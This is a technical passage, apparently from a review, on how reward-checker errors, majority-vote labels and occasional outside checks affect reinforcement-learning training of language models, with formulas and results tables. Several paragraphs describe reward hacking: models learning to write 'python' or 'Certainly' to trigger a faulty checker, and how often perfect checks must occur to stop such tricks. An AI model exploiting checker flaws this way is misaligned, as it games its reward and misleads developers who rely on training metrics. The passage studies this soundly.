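Reversing a minority of the rewards at random shrinks the expected update but doesn't change its direction. A real checker often errs at different rates on right and wrong answers. Suppose that it accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong answers with probability $f$, and that nothing else about the question or the response affects these probabilities. For a model with accuracy $a$, the expected reward is

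$$R = t\,a + f\,(1-a) = f + (t-f)\,a$$

The model's weights $\theta$ affect only $a$, so

$$\nabla_\theta R = (t-f)\,\nabla_\theta a$$

The expected update therefore points in the direction that raises accuracy, but is $t-f$ times as large as it would be with an error-free reward. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, the expected reward is $0.2 + 0.7a$. Raising accuracy from 30% to 60% raises the expected reward from 0.41 to 0.62, which is 70% of the increase an error-free reward would give. For a coin flip, $t = f$ and the expected update is zero. If $f$ is larger than $t$, training pushes the model towards wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi give the same formula and call $t-f$ by its statistical name, Youden's index.

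Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so this factor, $t-f$, is about 0.90. A language model acting as checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives about 0.50.

GRPO complicates this result because it divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors also change. In a large group, the push in favour of right responses, relative to a perfect checker, becomes

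$$(t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{R(1-R)}}$$

A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones can therefore have a different effect from one that accepts 70% of right answers and no wrong ones, even though $t-f$ is 0.7 for both.

| Accuracy on the question | Accepted responses that are right, $t=0.9$, $f=0.2$ | Relative push, $t=0.9$, $f=0.2$ | Relative push, $t=0.7$, $f=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
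| 5% | 19% | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 82% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 98% | 0.56 | 0.43 |

On hard questions, accepting wrong answers does much more damage than rejecting right ones. At 5% accuracy, four out of five accepted responses are wrong, even though the checker rejects 80% of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi review experiments that support this. On programming tasks with $t-f = 0.3$, a model scored 20.8 without checker errors, 16.0 when the errors were mostly rejections of right programs, and 14.6 when they were mostly acceptances of wrong ones.

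False acceptances also cause updates from questions that should have no effect on the model. When all 16 responses to a question are wrong, a checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers will still accept at least one of them about 97% of the time, and each resulting update pushes the model in a random direction.

### How much error models have tolerated

Gupta and Joshi compile experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted the reward:

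| Error in the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Rewards reversed on 50% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | No learning |
| Rewards reversed on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
| Rewards reversed for up to 15% of whole groups | Best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run |
| Rewards reversed for 10% of individual responses | Loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
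| The model's own wrong answers used as labels on 10% of questions | Average loss of 1.5 points on five mathematics benchmarks |
| The model's own wrong answers used as labels on all questions | Average loss of 9.8 points on the same benchmarks |
| Any response containing the word "python" accepted | Accuracy of 0.6% on arithmetic tasks, against 85.6% |

The model in the first row improved by 67 points even with 40% of its rewards reversed, which leaves $t-f$ at only 0.2. But it started at 4.8% on MATH-500, far below the 34% to 68% that other groups measured for Qwen2.5-7B, so much of its gain must have come from learning to answer in the expected format, which takes very little information. With 30% reversed, $t-f$ is 0.4 and the Llama model should only have learned more slowly, but it collapsed. The formula gives the direction of the average update but doesn't guarantee that a particular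 model will learn despite the noise around that average.

Reward errors on individual responses do more harm than errors on whole groups. This is probably because reversing a whole group's rewards has no effect when all the responses earned the same reward, since the rewards remain equal. If only one response's reward is reversed in an otherwise unanimous group of 16, that response receives an advantage of 3.87 or −3.87, the largest possible magnitude.

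The loss was only 9.8 points when every label was wrong. If the gains depended mainly on rewarding right answers, training on only wrong labels should have eliminated them. Similarly, in Shao and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with incorrect labels finished only five points behind training with true answers. Tolerance to label errors and gains from spurious rewards seem to be partly the same phenomenon.

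The effect of reversed rewards also depends on the training settings. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and no clipping, randomly reversed rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the clip recovered about six points in a short test. Tolerance measured in one setup may therefore not hold in another.

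The "python" experiment differs because the checker's mistake depended on something the model could choose to write, so the model learned to write it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. A checker that accepted responses beginning with "Certainly" held accuracy at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

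### Why votes do not make random errors

The noise formula assumes that $t$ and $f$ are the same for every question, and majority votes violate this. Take a question on which the majority is right. Every right response earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, so $t = 1$, $f = 0$ and $t - f = 1$. Now take a question to which the model gives the right answer twice in ten attempts, a common wrong answer five times and other wrong answers three times. No right response earns a reward, and five of the eight wrong ones do, so

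$$t - f = 0 - \tfrac{5}{8} = -0.625$$

Each time the second question comes up, training pushes the model away from the right answer. The vote usually repeats its mistake because it reflects the answers the model often gives, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out over repeated passes. The reward also favours a wrong answer that the model already writes frequently, so the model needs no exploration to find it.

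How much damage this does depends on the mix of questions. The push in favour of right responses is $(t-f)\,a(1-a)$ before GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose that the model's right majorities have five votes out of ten, and that its wrong majorities look like the example above. The push is then $+0.25$ on questions with a right label and $-0.10$ on those with a wrong one. If a share $q$ of the labels is right, the average push is

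$$0.25\,q - 0.10\,(1-q)$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is above 29%. True answers would have given $0.25\,q + 0.16\,(1-q)$. With the accuracies that Gemini measured for R-Zero's labels, the votes would provide 66% of the push from true answers in round one, 46% in round two, 35% in round three and 24% in round four. These vote counts are invented, but they agree with R-Zero's results in one respect, since they explain how a model can improve when most of its labels are wrong. They don't explain why accuracy fell in round four, when the average push should still have been positive. The average leaves out errors that line up across questions, such as a habit of giving the same answer to everything.

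The error rate also changed during training in other runs. In one of Gupta and Joshi's majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the model's reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the decline. Average accuracy can also hide some of the damage. Across three models in another study, 21.6% of problems became unsolvable during test-time training and 0.7% became newly solvable, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

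Researchers can correct for random errors when they know $t$ and $f$. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed on labels made from the model's own wrong answers, even when it used the true error rates. An overall rate does not identify which questions have the wrong label.

*TTVS* is designed to make the votes less dependent on wording. The model paraphrases each unlabelled test question, and part of the training takes a single vote across all the versions. Qwen3-4B averaged 61.5% across three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, compared with 54.0% for ordinary TTRL. Pooling the votes can correct a misreading of one phrasing, but not a mathematical mistake that the model makes on every version. The model also sees its majority answer when it writes the paraphrases and is told to write questions that share that answer, so a wrong vote can influence the new questions too.

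### Whether occasional outside checks are enough

Occasional outside checks may be enough because majority votes are often right, so the checks only have to correct the rest. Gupta and Joshi cite three experiments that support this. One group rewarded the majority answer only if a Lean proof confirmed it, and their model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, against 35.56 when trained with true answers. A second group obtained labels for 20% of the problems, which prevented collapse when they chose the problems carefully. A third group weighted the votes using an external tool. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool accepted were right, but the weighted votes still beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

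*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports an even stronger result with EasyRL, which uses true answers for a small set of easy questions and lets the model label the rest over three rounds. With true answers for 10% of the data, EasyRL scored higher on average across five mathematics benchmarks than GRPO did with true answers for all of it. Its pseudo-labels improved each round even as the questions got harder, whereas R-Zero's got worse. True answers for easy questions may have given the model a reliable start that R-Zero's Solver lacked. But those answers alone can't explain why EasyRL beat GRPO with full labels, so the order or choice of questions must also have helped.

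*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human data to R-Zero's loop. The Challenger sees human-written examples when it writes questions, and the Solver trains on a mixture of human and generated tasks. Huang and colleagues instead added the outside check at the end, training Qwen3-4B-Base on labelled problems after R-Zero. The model scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on those problems alone. This suggests that labels can be useful after self-play, but doesn't show whether they would have stopped the decline in round four.

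The evidence against occasional checks is that it matters a great deal where they fall. The group that bought labels for 20% of the problems did not prevent collapse when it picked the problems at random. The example with two right answers out of ten suggests why. If true answers replace the votes on a random share $s$ of such questions, the average value of $t-f$ becomes

$$s - 0.625\,(1-s)$$

At $s = 0.2$ this is −0.30, so training still pushes the model away from the right answers. It turns positive only above $s = 0.38$. But if wrong majorities make up 20% of all questions and the labels go to exactly those, the problem disappears. Choosing those questions is hard because the votes alone can't identify them.

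Checks must also be frequent if the model can exploit the ordinary reward. Suppose that some trick always passes the ordinary checker but never produces a right answer, while honest responses earn their accuracy $a$ under either checker. If a perfect check sets the reward on a share $s$ of the steps, the trick earns $1-s$ on average and an honest response earns $a$. The trick pays whenever

$$s < 1 - a$$

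A model with 50% accuracy needs a perfect check on half of the steps, and a model with 10% accuracy needs one on nine steps out of ten. The need is therefore greatest early in training or on hard questions, when accuracy is lowest. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a perfect check every ten steps meant that progress was delayed instead of stopping permanently, but preventing collapse took a check every second step.

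Even then, the model kept writing the text that triggered the false acceptances. This makes sense because a correct response that contains the trigger still earns the full reward from both checkers. Occasional outside checks remove the benefit of being wrong, but the model would still be writing the trigger that the faulty checker rewards if those checks later stopped.

The experiments with sparse checks used small models and short runs, and the outside checks were imperfect. The Lean method translates each answer into a formal statement before checking it, and Gupta and Joshi put its precision at 84.5%, so roughly one accepted answer in six was wrong. Training with this method still matched training with true answers, probably because translation errors are harder for a model to exploit than a fixed phrase.

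Checks of this kind do not exist for most writing, advice or open-ended research. *J-Zero* (2026) extends the loop to such tasks by training a judge alongside the Challenger and the Solver. The judge learns from predefined preference pairs, in which one answer is marked as better than another, so some outside judgment enters before the loop starts. The judge then has to stay accurate as the Solver changes. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison in which models improved when trained with judges that were at least 92% accurate, but ended up worse than they started when trained with judges that were at most 81% accurate.
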